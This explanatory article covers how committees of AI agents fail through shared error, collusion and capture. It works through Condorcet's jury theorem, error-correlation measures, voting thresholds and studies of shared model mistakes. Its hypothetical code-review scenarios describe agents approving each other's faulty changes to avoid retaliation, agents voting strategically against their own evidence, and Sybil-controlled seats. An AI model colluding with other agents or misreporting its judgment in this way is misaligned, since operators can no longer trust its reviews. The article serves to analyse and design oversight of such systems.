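# Collusion, shared error and capture in committees of AI agents

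## What is a committee of AI agents, and how can its decision go wrong?

A committee of AI agents is a set of agents with a rule for combining their separate judgments into one decision. Such committees review software, grade the answers of other AI systems and settle bets on world events. Like juries and second medical opinions, they are meant to keep one member's mistake from becoming the mistake of the whole group. This often works with people, but it is less certain with AI agents because several members may be copies of the same program, may have been trained on the same text, or may all be controlled by the same owner.

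A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word, which enables it to answer questions and follow instructions. Developers turn it into an agent by adding instructions and software that let it work on a task over several steps. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual parts: tools the model can use, a memory of earlier steps, and often a loop in which it makes a plan, takes a step, looks at the result and plans again. An agent that reviews code, for example, opens the files, runs the tests, reads the results and gives a verdict.

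Each seat on a committee has one vote, and the seats can be filled by different models or by copies of the same model. Under a k-of-n voting rule, the committee accepts a proposal if at least k of its n members approve it. In a committee of nine, k = 5 requires a majority and k = 9 requires unanimity. A higher k stops more bad proposals, but it also makes it easier for one stubborn member to block a good one.

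### Ways of deciding together

The simplest committee is a single model asked the same question several times, say nine. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so its answers can differ somewhat, and a program keeps the most common one. This reduces occasional errors, such as a misread date, but not mistakes the model makes nearly every time.

Panels of different models are an attempt to deal with that. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three models from three makers (OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B) the same packet of sources and asked each one separately whether an event had happened. Two matching answers decided the question. In another version, each model read the other two models' reasoning, without their names, and could change its answer before the final count.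 This discussion is meant to let one member's good argument correct another's error, but a bad argument can also spread this way.

In software work, agents may review one another's changes instead of having separate judges. One agent writes a change, some number of others must approve it before it goes live, and the roles switch for the next change. A large population of agents may also settle a question without voting. Hundreds of agents interact in pairs, each tends to repeat whatever worked in its last few encounters, and eventually nearly all of them use the same name or format for something.

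### What people hope to get from them

The hopes for AI committees are easiest to see in prediction markets, because money depends on the verdict. These markets sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so someone has to declare whether it did. At Kalshi, a US exchange, staff decide. Its rival Polymarket sends disputed cases to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, weighted by how many tokens each holds. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026) reports that more than 1,150 Polymarket markets had already gone to such a vote that year, and that in most disputes the ten largest wallets held over half the voting power. *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, by Gensyn, a company whose own markets rely on AI settlement, cites a Wall Street Journal investigation of May 2026 that found more than 300 disputes over a year in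 which a voter held an open position in the disputed market.

AI judges appeal to the political economist Andrew Hall largely because they own no tokens. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, he proposes that each contract name its judge in advance, including the model version and the prompt, so that traders can inspect both before they bet. Hall has a single model in mind. Gensyn's current product also uses a single model, chosen by the person who creates the market, according to Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works*. Hall accepts that the model will make mistakes, and thinks traders can allow for them in the price as long as they are predictable. But Gensyn points out that a model's errors tend to follow patterns, and that the judge is easy to exploit if an attacker can learn a pattern beforehand.

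GenLayer, a blockchain project, uses a panel of AI models to decide cases. Its validators (the computers that check transactions) run different models. A leader proposes a result, the others work out the case independently and submit encrypted votes, and a majority accepts or rejects the proposal. Anyone can then appeal to a new and larger set of validators. The project cites Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about when a majority does better than its individual members. It selects validators at random so that an attacker cannot know whom to target, and it expects that an input crafted to fool one model will rarely fool most of the others. The Swarm Oracle Protocol, a smaller project listed by Chainlink, lets UMA holders hand their votes to a committee of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. At least three models must take part and more than half must agree.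 If the models disagree, the protocol casts no vote. According to *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets*, published by Chainlink, the company is also building a system for more subjective markets, which will combine several data providers with frontier AI models and trading data.

Kota compared the majority answer of three models with the best single model on 1,189 settled Kalshi questions. The majority was right 82.9% of the time and the single model 82.4%, a difference of six questions.

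The other common uses have been tested less in public. Software teams hope that agents can review code as fast as other agents write it. Companies hope that when several agents do the same check, such as screening a payment for fraud, one will catch what another misses. Reid and colleagues grant that a vote among agents can correct individual errors, but their main warning is that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents."

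### One faulty change, three explanations

Suppose a company runs a payments service and lets nine agents decide whether changes to its code are safe. A change goes through if five of them approve it. One change makes refunds faster, but it has a fault. If a customer sends two refund requests at the same instant, the service pays both. No test checks for this. The committee approves the change, and the company loses money.

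Perhaps all nine agents run on the same model, which gives too much weight to passing tests and almost never checks how code handles simultaneous requests. Each agent reads the code alone and misses the fault, and the vote is nine to none. This is correlated error, the tendency of members to be wrong on the same cases more often than independent members would be, and it can occur without any contact between them. If each agent misses one such fault in five, and they miss them independently, a majority of nine will miss about one in fifty. If they always miss the same ones, the committee will miss one in five, as a single agent would.

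Reid and colleagues call the result "monoculture collapse" and add that it can also affect different models, since their makers use overlapping training data and similar designs and training methods. Results from Kota's panel support this. One question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The sources put the cuts at about $625 billion in the House bill and over $200 billion more than that in the Senate bill. All three models found these figures but wrongly answered no, because no source stated that a bill had become law. By Kota's counts, the panel was unanimous on 978 questions and wrong on 114 of them, which account for more than half of its 203 errors.

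Suppose instead that the nine agents run on various models, and six of them find the fault in the same change. These agents also write code, and each keeps notes on past reviews. After some months, the notes show that an agent which rejects a colleague's change soon has its own changes rejected. So three of the six approve the change anyway, as do the three that missed the fault, giving it six approvals.

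This is collusion, in which some members coordinate, by agreement or by habit, towards an end that goes against the committee's task or rules. The three agents exchanged no message about the refund change and may never have agreed to anything, but a settled practice of approving each other's work is enough. If the nine members had divided the job so that some checked security and others checked speed, that would not have been collusion, because their coordination would have served the task.

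In the third story, three agents vote first, in the open, and argue at length and confidently, but wrongly, that the database blocks double refunds. Four of the other six had found the fault, but they drop their objections and the change passes. Reid and colleagues call this "conformity bias" and note that it can also occur in plain voting if agents can see each other's votes. The three agents may sincerely believe what they argue. In a cruder version, the contractor who wrote the change runs five of the nine agents under five names and has told them all to approve. The other four object and lose by five to four. This use of false identities to gain several seats is known as a Sybil attack.

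Both versions are capture, a state in which a subset of members, or an outsider who controls them, determines the committee's decision. A subset always decides in the sense that any five approvals carry the vote, but in a captured committee the decision follows the same few members whatever the others find. Capture can also happen with human voters. Gensyn describes a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would sign a minerals deal with the United States, where one holder with more than 25% of UMA tokens forced a "yes" without any evidence of a deal. A share well short of half can be enough because small holders often don't vote. The transaction fee makes voting a waste of money for them, as the Swarm Oracle description on Chainlink's site explains.

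Capture concerns who decides, so a captured committee can still make correct decisions for years. The Journal's investigation found that nine wallets controlled nearly half of the voting power in Polymarket disputes and had been on the winning side of nearly every dispute they voted in. These wins could mean that the wallets decide the outcomes, or only that they are usually right, along with everyone else.

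### How the failures combine

A group too small to capture a committee can still get its way when other members make honest mistakes. Suppose four of nine agents form a bloc, meaning that they always vote the same way regardless of the case, and this bloc approves every change. A faulty change then needs only one more vote for a majority. If each of the other five agents independently misses one fault in five, at least one of them will miss a given fault about two times in three, and the faulty change will pass.

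Correlated error also makes it easier for an outsider to capture the committee. A misleading code comment that fools one copy of a model will probably fool all nine, so whoever writes it can control the vote without holding a seat. Delegation can make this worse. The Swarm Oracle Protocol casts all the tokens delegated to it in one transaction, so a mistake shared by its models would affect all those votes at once.

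The boundaries between shared error, collusion and capture are not always sharp. If nine copies of a model all judge code in their own style leniently, they have a shared bias. If they do so because they expect the same treatment in return, that is closer to collusion, though the votes look identical. The contractor's five agents also resemble a conspiracy, but the contractor is the only party involved.

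### Changes that would tell them apart

You can seldom tell from the vote count which explanation is true. A better way is to repeat the review with one thing different: use other models, question the agents separately, or put other people in charge of the seats. For the refund change, we would expect roughly the following results.

| What went wrong | Other models in the seats | Each agent questioned alone, without its notes or the author's name | Seats given to other operators |
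|---|---|---|---|
| All nine share a blind spot | Some agents probably find the fault | Still nine approvals | No change if the new operators use the same model |
| Agents pass each other's work | Little change if the new models inherit the old notes | Objections appear | Objections appear if the new agents have no history together |
| Three agents sway the rest | Depends on how easily the new models give way | Objections appear | Objections appear once the three are gone |
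| One party holds five seats | No change, as the party gives the new models the same orders | No change | Objections appear |

None of these tests is conclusive. Changing the models is a weak test if the evidence stays the same. Kota's three models all wrongly denied that the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season, because none of the ten sources in their shared packet mentioned him. A fourth model with the same packet would very likely have made the same mistake. Questioning the agents separately, without their notes, can miss collusion they learned in training, because the habit remains. Replacing the seat holders helps only if the new ones are independent of whoever captured the old ones. An appeal to a larger set of validators, as in GenLayer's design, can correct a captured panel's decision, but not if the same party runs much of the pool from which the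 second panel is drawn.

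## When does a majority do better than a single agent?

A majority does better than a single agent if its members are right more often than not and tend to make their mistakes on different questions. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked this out in 1785 with juries in mind. His result applies when an odd number of members vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and each member picks the correct answer with probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows.

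The probability of a correct majority is the sum of the probabilities of all the vote counts in which the right answer wins:

P(n, p) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, with i running from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i members out of n. Suppose three members are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, because any of the three may be the one that errs. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784. With nine members, the sum runs from five correct votes to nine and comes to 0.90. If each member is right less than half the time, a majority does worse than a single member. For example, nine members who are each right 40% of the time give a correct majority only 27% of the time.

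### What the theorem assumes

Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, lists four assumptions of the theorem. The group chooses between two alternatives by simple majority, each member is right more than half the time, all members are equally accurate, and they vote independently. Most work on the theorem also assumes sincere voting, meaning that each member votes for the answer its own evidence supports. The theorem further requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on how the group decides, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out. The question of whether a code change will pay some refunds twice has such an answer, but the question of whether the code is elegant may not.

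The limit to two options matters least, since later authors have extended the theorem to votes among several. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) describes a version that combines any finite number of options with unequal members and an opinion leader who sways the rest.

Whether the members are equally accurate matters more. Suppose three independent members are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. Their majority is right 79.2% of the time, slightly more than the 78.4% for three equally accurate members with the same 70% average, but less than the 90% for the best member alone. Arrhenius and Markström (2024) explain in *More, better or different?* that an average above one half is enough for very large groups, but this doesn't hold for a committee of nine, where adding a weak member can make a strong panel less accurate.

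Arrhenius and Markström also consider a committee whose members must share a fixed amount of time. Suppose accuracy starts at 50% and rises by ten percentage points for every hour of work. With three hours, one member reaches 80%. Three members with an hour each reach 60%, and their majority reaches only 64.8%. In this model, the three do better than one member only if they learn more than twice as fast, for instance by sharing what they find. Anyone who pays for agents by the hour faces the same choice, but several agents become the better option once a single agent has stopped improving with more time.

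Even a committee that meets every condition will often look divided. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often at least two members end up on each side. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the committee splits this way 61% of the time. If the advisers are each right less than 80% of the time, such a split becomes more likely than a correct majority as the committee grows. At 70%, this happens once the committee has 14 members.

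A split vote should still lower confidence in that verdict. A 14-member panel with individual accuracy 0.7 has a correct majority 93.8% of the time, but after an 8–6 vote the probability that the majority is right falls to 84.5%. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, only the margin matters, because each vote for one answer cancels one for the other. An 8–6 vote therefore gives as much evidence as a 2–0 vote from two members. This calculation assumes independence, which is the hardest of the assumptions to meet.

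### Independence takes more than a secret ballot

Shared evidence or training can correlate agents' votes even if the agents never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore warns against confusing a lack of influence between voters with statistical independence. A secret ballot prevents voters from influencing each other, but one voter's error can still be a sign that the shared evidence was misleading, which makes it more likely that the others erred too.

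Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that the classical jury theorem needs the truth itself to be the latest common cause of all votes. In a courtroom, the evidence that every juror hears is usually a later common cause. A huge population therefore cannot be more reliable than the few sources everyone relies on, as Pivato (2017) points out in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*. On Kota's question about Glen Powell, a hundred models given the same packet would have done no better than three.

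Applying the theorem separately to each kind of case usually doesn't solve the problem of shared evidence. Members' remaining errors may well be independent once we hold that evidence fixed. But the theorem then requires members to be right more than half the time on every kind of case, and they usually aren't when the evidence points the wrong way. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

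For example, the evidence might be good on four-fifths of the questions, where each agent is right five times in six, and misleading on the other fifth, where each agent is right only one time in six. Overall, an agent is still right 70% of the time, as before. But a majority of three is now right 75.6% of the time instead of 78.4%, and a majority of nine 79.5% instead of 90%. As more agents are added, the figure approaches 80%, because the group becomes nearly certain to get the questions with good evidence right and the misleading ones wrong. A majority still does better than a single agent here, but its accuracy can't exceed the share of questions on which the evidence is good.

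### The effective number of votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this loss with a formula from survey statistics. For each pair of judges, mark every question 1 if a judge got it wrong and 0 if right, and compute the correlation between the two lists. The average over all pairs is φ (phi). It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. For n members, the effective number of votes is

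n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

Averaging many votes reduces random variation, but less so when the votes are correlated. The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of the actual votes. Nine members count as nine independent votes if φ is 0, as 2.1 if φ is 0.4, and as one if φ is 1. At φ = 0.4, the number never goes above 1/φ, which is 2.5, however many members join.

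In the example with the misleading fifth, φ is about 0.34, so nine agents supply about 2.4 effective votes. Putting 2.4 into Condorcet's formula would not give the majority's accuracy, because committees with the same individual accuracy and the same φ can have different majority accuracies. For example, a second committee's members might also be 70% accurate with a φ of 0.34, but all copy a single judgment on about a third of the questions and judge independently on the rest. With nine members, its majority is right 83% of the time, against 79.5% for the first committee. As the committees grow, these figures approach 90% and 80%.

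Kaniovski points out that accuracy and pairwise correlation don't determine how well a majority does, because they leave open how often three, four or nine members err together. In one of his models, positive correlation always hurts a competent jury, and adding members can lower its accuracy until the jury passes a certain size. In another, a jury with the same pairwise correlations loses no accuracy. The effective number of votes is best read as a measure of redundancy, and a panel with a low one can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), which tests AI judges on product labels for online shops, reports about 2.6 effective votes from 21 judge configurations, but the panel still did better than each of its judges.

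Pairwise correlations do give a guarantee, though a weak one. Krishna Ladha proved it in 1992, and Arrhenius and Markström restate it:

P(correct majority) ≥ d² / (σ² + d²)

Here d is the expected number of correct votes minus half the number of votes, and σ² is the variance of the number of correct votes, which grows when members err together. For nine independent members with accuracy 0.7, d is 1.8 and σ² is 1.89, so the guaranteed probability of a correct majority is 63%, while the actual probability is 90%. With φ at 0.34, the guarantee falls to 32%, although both committees above do far better.

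Ladha's result implies that, if every pair has the same correlation, the guarantee for a large group approaches certainty only when the effective number of votes grows without limit. This requires the average correlation to shrink towards zero as members join. Recruiting people from ever more varied backgrounds might come close to this, but adding copies of one model can't, because each new copy is as correlated with the others as they already are with each other. A majority of copies may still beat the average member, but *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that the advantage declines as correlation rises.

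The same theorem shows that negative correlation between agents' errors helps. Suppose exactly five of nine agents are right on every question, but which five varies so that each agent is right about 56% of the time. The majority is then always right. Nobody knows how to build such a committee, but the example shows that adding an agent that is wrong on different questions from the others can help, even if it is no more accurate than they are.

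### Why a correlated majority hits a floor

To find how much error remains in a very large committee, we need a model of how the errors arise. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, borrow one from credit risk, where it describes loans that default together. Each case gives every member a hidden score for how strongly the case pushes it towards a mistake. Part of the score is the same for all members and part is the member's own:

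score = √ρ × (shared part) + √(1 − ρ) × (own part)

Both parts follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A member errs when its score exceeds a cutoff, which we set so that the member is right with probability p. The latent correlation, ρ (rho), is the correlation between two members' hidden scores.

In a very large committee the members' own parts cancel out, but the shared part stays. On a case where the shared part alone goes above the cutoff, more than half of the members err, and adding members only makes the wrong majority more certain. Majority error therefore can't fall below

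Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. For p = 0.8, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.84. If ρ is 0.58, close to the average that Li and Hai estimate for openly available models from different families, we divide 0.84 by √0.58 = 0.76 and get 1.11. An infinite committee then errs as often as a standard normal variable falls below −1.11, which is about 13% of the time, compared with 20% for one member. A committee of nine gets most of that gain, with its majority erring on about 15% of cases. If the nine members were independent, their majority would err on 2%.

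The two correlations are easy to confuse. φ measures the correlation between members' mistakes, which we can count, while ρ measures the correlation between the hidden scores behind those mistakes, which we have to infer with a model. At an accuracy of 0.8, a ρ of 0.58 corresponds to a φ of only about 0.35, because two members can have similar scores and still fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. The floor formula uses ρ, so putting in 0.35 gives a floor of 8% instead of 13% and makes the committee look safer than it is. Using ρ instead of φ in the formula for effective votes would make the committee look worse than it is.

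Li and Hai also prove that in this model some error remains under any rule that uses only the votes. A rule that also uses the members' reasons has more information. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, split each agent's reasoning into steps, merge the steps that agents share, and ask another model to compare the arguments where they diverge. On questions where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, a majority vote is always wrong, but their method got 65% right on a set of school maths problems and 82% on a set of competition problems. Across all questions, its advantage was about three percentage points. If every agent makes the same error, there is no disagreement to examine, and the model that compares the arguments can itself miss some kinds of error.

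### How many approvals to require

So far, accepting a bad proposal and rejecting a good one have counted as equally serious mistakes. Raising k in a k-of-n rule makes the committee less likely to accept bad proposals but more likely to reject good ones. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz described this trade-off for human organisations, and Li and Hai apply it to AI agents.

Suppose three members each approve good proposals 80% of the time and bad ones 25% of the time, and they vote independently. If one approval is enough, a good proposal fails only when all three reject it, with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, but a bad proposal passes 58% of the time. If all three must approve, a bad proposal passes with probability 0.25³, or 1.6%, but almost half of the good ones fail. Under majority rule, both error rates fall between these extremes.

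Suppose instead that the three members' votes are correlated. On a random half of the proposals, they all copy one judgment, which is no more accurate than usual. The table also shows the extreme case in which they always vote alike.

| Approvals required | Independent members: good / bad accepted | Copying on half the proposals: good / bad accepted | Always voting alike: good / bad accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
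| One of three | 99.2% / 57.8% | 89.6% / 41.4% | 80% / 25% |
| Two of three | 89.6% / 15.6% | 84.8% / 20.3% | 80% / 25% |
| Three of three | 51.2% / 1.6% | 65.6% / 13.3% | 80% / 25% |

Each rule gets worse at what it was good at. Accepting on a single approval is mainly meant to rescue good proposals, but the share of them it rejects rises from 0.8% to 10.4%. Unanimity is meant to stop bad proposals, but it now lets through eight times as many. Majority voting gets worse at both. When the members always vote alike, all three rules give the same result, and a company paying for three reviews learns no more than it would from one.

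The best k depends on how common bad proposals are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one code change in ten is bad, and accepting a bad change does 50 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, unanimity does the least harm of the three rules for the three independent members above, even though it rejects half of the good changes. A majority vote is barely better than rejecting every change unread. If both mistakes are equally harmful and half of the changes are bad, a majority vote does the least harm.

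Li and Hai tested how much this choice matters in practice, using 174,384 votes from 28 language models on fact checking, maths marking, code review and spotting common misconceptions. They chose thresholds on half of the items and measured the loss on the other half. Simple majority had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold k to suit the losses from wrong decisions, while still treating the members as independent, reduced this to 52.50. Taking correlation into account changed the recommended k in about 41% of cases, but only reduced the average loss further to 50.77. Most of the improvement therefore came from not using majority rule by default.

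Errors can also be more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, and then unanimous approval may be a bad sign. For example, nine agents might judge good proposals independently, approving each with probability 0.8, but all follow the same misleading cue on bad proposals, so that all nine approve 25% of the time and none does otherwise. A good proposal gets nine approvals only 13% of the time. If good and bad proposals are equally common, a 9–0 vote in favour means the proposal is probably bad, while an 8–1 vote means it is certainly good. Real committees are less extreme, but Li and Hai show that the same reversal can occur in their model whenever errors are correlated in this way.

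### Members who think about the voting rule

All of this assumes that members vote as their own evidence suggests. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in 1996 that voting this way can be irrational even when every member wants the group to be right. A member's vote affects the result only when it breaks what would otherwise be a deadlock, so a rational member considers what must be true in that case. As Pivato explains, the others must have voted in a particular way, and that is itself evidence about the right answer.

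A jury of three can convict only if all three jurors vote to convict. Guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the jurors consider a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and each has private evidence that is right 80% of the time. One juror's evidence points to innocence. Her vote matters only if the other two vote to convict. If they vote sincerely, both have evidence of guilt, which together outweighs hers. The odds are then four to one that the defendant is guilty, so she should vote to convict.

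If every juror always reasoned like this, they would all vote to convict regardless of the evidence, and a vote to convict would give the others no information. In the stable outcome, a juror with evidence of innocence votes to convict two times in seven. The jury then convicts an innocent defendant 7.9% of the time, compared with 0.8% if all three voted sincerely.

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that the effect can make unanimity worse than majority rule at protecting innocent defendants. With nine jurors and otherwise the same numbers, strategic jurors under unanimity convict about 13% of innocent defendants, while sincere jurors under majority rule convict 2%. Jurors also have no reason to vote against their evidence under majority rule. A juror's vote is decisive only when the other eight split four to four, and then the others' evidence cancels out and her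 own should decide her vote.

Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002) prove more generally that voting on one's own evidence is rational only if the group is already using the best k for its purposes, and sometimes not even then. However, Pivato cites a 1998 theorem by Andrew McLennan, which implies that if all members want the correct answer, the way of voting that gives the group its best chance of being right is also stable, meaning that no member can improve matters by departing from it. Even in the three-juror example, strategic voting reduces the total number of mistakes, because the jury convicts 63% of the guilty instead of 51%, though it also convicts more of the innocent, whom unanimity was meant to protect.

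An AI agent may never reason like this if its instructions ask only whether a change is safe, but it could start to if they also mention that eight other agents must approve. A company that wants honest judgments could leave the voting rule out of the instructions. It would still have to choose k well, because hiding the rule doesn't change the balance between the two kinds of mistake.

### When majorities contradict each other

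Many decisions depend on more than one question. Suppose three agents review a change to the refund service, and company policy is to approve it only if the change handles simultaneous requests correctly and keeps customer data private.

| Agent | Handles simultaneous requests? | Keeps data private? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
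| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee finds by two votes to one that the change meets each condition, yet rejects the change by two votes to one, so it is inconsistent even though every agent is consistent. This is called the discursive dilemma, or the doctrinal paradox. It can arise without reasoning errors or collusion, and it gets worse with more conditions. With three conditions, if a different fifth of the members objects to each one, every condition has 80% support but 60% of the members reject the proposal.

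The committee can vote on each condition and derive the verdict from those votes, or it can vote on the verdict alone. Neither method is always more accurate. Suppose each agent is right about each condition 80% of the time, independently. If the change meets both conditions, voting on the conditions approves it 80% of the time, and voting on the verdict approves it 70% of the time. If the change fails one condition, voting on the conditions wrongly approves it 9% of the time, and voting on the verdict does so 7% of the time. Voting on the conditions therefore works somewhat like lowering k, in that it approves more good changes and more bad ones.

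It also leaves a record of which condition failed, which helps whoever has to fix the code. But the company should choose the method before the agents vote, because in a case like the one in the table, anyone who can choose it afterwards decides whether the change goes live.

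## How often do today's models make the same mistakes?

Different models make the same mistakes so often that nine of them can provide little more information than two independent voters. Kohli found this using judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The judges took three language tests of 1,000 items each. In two, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations for a short series of events. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer counted as correct.

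| Test | Effective votes of nine judges | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent | Effective votes of ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 5.79 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 4.78 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 4.03 |

The judges' majority votes score 8 to 22 percentage points lower than they would if the judges erred independently. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51, at least half of the human annotators had chosen the correct label. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly reduced the number of effective votes, to 1.94.

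### Shared errors or hard questions?

Independent judges can also make the same mistakes because some items are hard for all of them. To measure how much of the correlation comes from difficulty, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how evenly the 100 people had split. Kohli then recorded how often each judge gave each label in each group, and simulated each judge's votes separately by drawing from these records. The simulated judges do worse on hard items, as the real ones do, but their errors are otherwise independent. Their majority was right about 94% of the time on MNLI. Shared difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall on MNLI, or 14% with ten groups instead of three, and at most about a third on any of the tests.

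Kohli got the same result from a second check, which shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty. This preserves the judge's error rate but breaks any link beyond shared difficulty between its errors and those of the other judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors (φ) was 0.39 before shuffling and 0.06 after, and none of the 10,000 shuffles reached 0.39.

Both checks measure difficulty by human disagreement, so a question that people find easy and every model finds hard counts as a shared error. That is reasonable for a committee, since none of its members would catch the mistake. Some of the "errors" are debatable, which is a bigger problem. Of the 51 items that all nine judges missed, 36 were in the third of the test on which people disagreed most. Kohli therefore repeated the measurement on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two chatbot replies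 and the answers are fixed. The nine judges again amounted to about two effective votes, although the shortfall was only 7 points because they were right more often.

The comparison with people is less reliable. Kohli drew ten of the human labels for each item and found that they amounted to 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. But the same hundred people also defined the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them shared would count as correct. This makes people look more independent than they are. An answer key from another source would make the comparison fairer.

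Forecasting studies also suggest that models share errors, but the evidence has a similar weakness. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Earlier work on human forecasters found 0.1 to 0.3. A forecast's error is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors. The 0.77 therefore can't be compared directly with φ.

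### From copies to competitors

How much the mistakes overlap depends first on whether a committee's members all run the same model. Li and Hai had 28 models each judge about 400 items in each of four tasks, once with randomness off and three times with it on.

Repeated samples from one model gave nearly identical votes, with a median latent correlation (ρ) of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority of three samples reduced the loss by 0.001, compared with an average loss of 0.60 for majority committees. For openly available models from different families, ρ averaged 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. At the accuracies in these studies, that corresponds to a φ of roughly 0.35 to 0.4, so Li and Hai's result agrees closely with Kohli's despite the different tasks and models. These averages exclude models that approved or rejected nearly everything, because nobody can estimate a correlation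 from votes that hardly vary.

When a question has more than two options, it also matters whether models choose the same wrong answer, because scattered wrong answers rarely outvote a right one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, two models that both missed a question gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

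Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 also beat the vote on their own. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

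Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group "knows" the answer but that voting can't recover it. The figure is weak support for this, because if fifteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on about 98.7% of the questions.

### Why the errors are alike

Shared training data is the obvious possible cause, but it is hard to test because developers seldom publish what they train on, so researchers look at what else models with similar errors have in common. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their mistakes about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two models with the same basic design about 8 points more often. Pairs of accurate models also agreed on their mistakes more often, even when their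 makers and designs differed.

Other studies find that sharing a maker matters less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, φ was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and averaged 0.39 for models from different families. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from competing companies. Li and Hai found no clear effect of family once they allowed for ability and task. On the Colombian questions, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

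Greater ability may itself make models more alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models using a score that is 0 if two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 if they agree completely. Among models from different developers, the score rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on hard questions, which is evidence against the explanation that strong models make the same mistakes simply because they miss only the hardest questions.

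Faulty tests could also make models appear to share errors, since several strong models may give the right answer where the answer key is wrong. Manrique and colleagues found a defective question in their benchmark, with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Only one of the 15 models gave the expected answer.

Developers also train models in similar ways. After a model has learned from raw text, they tune it on examples of good answers and often on people's preferences between answers. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rises more steeply with accuracy among tuned models, and suggested that similar tuning data may be the reason. For example, the similarity score for Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 before tuning and 0.17 after.

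They add that a different design may not be enough to make models diverse, because a Falcon model built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer design, still resembled its transformer sibling. But the tuned Mamba model scored only 0.07 against Llama, compared with 0.17 for the transformer. This comparison involves only a handful of small models, so it shows that unusual designs are worth testing but doesn't establish that they solve the problem.

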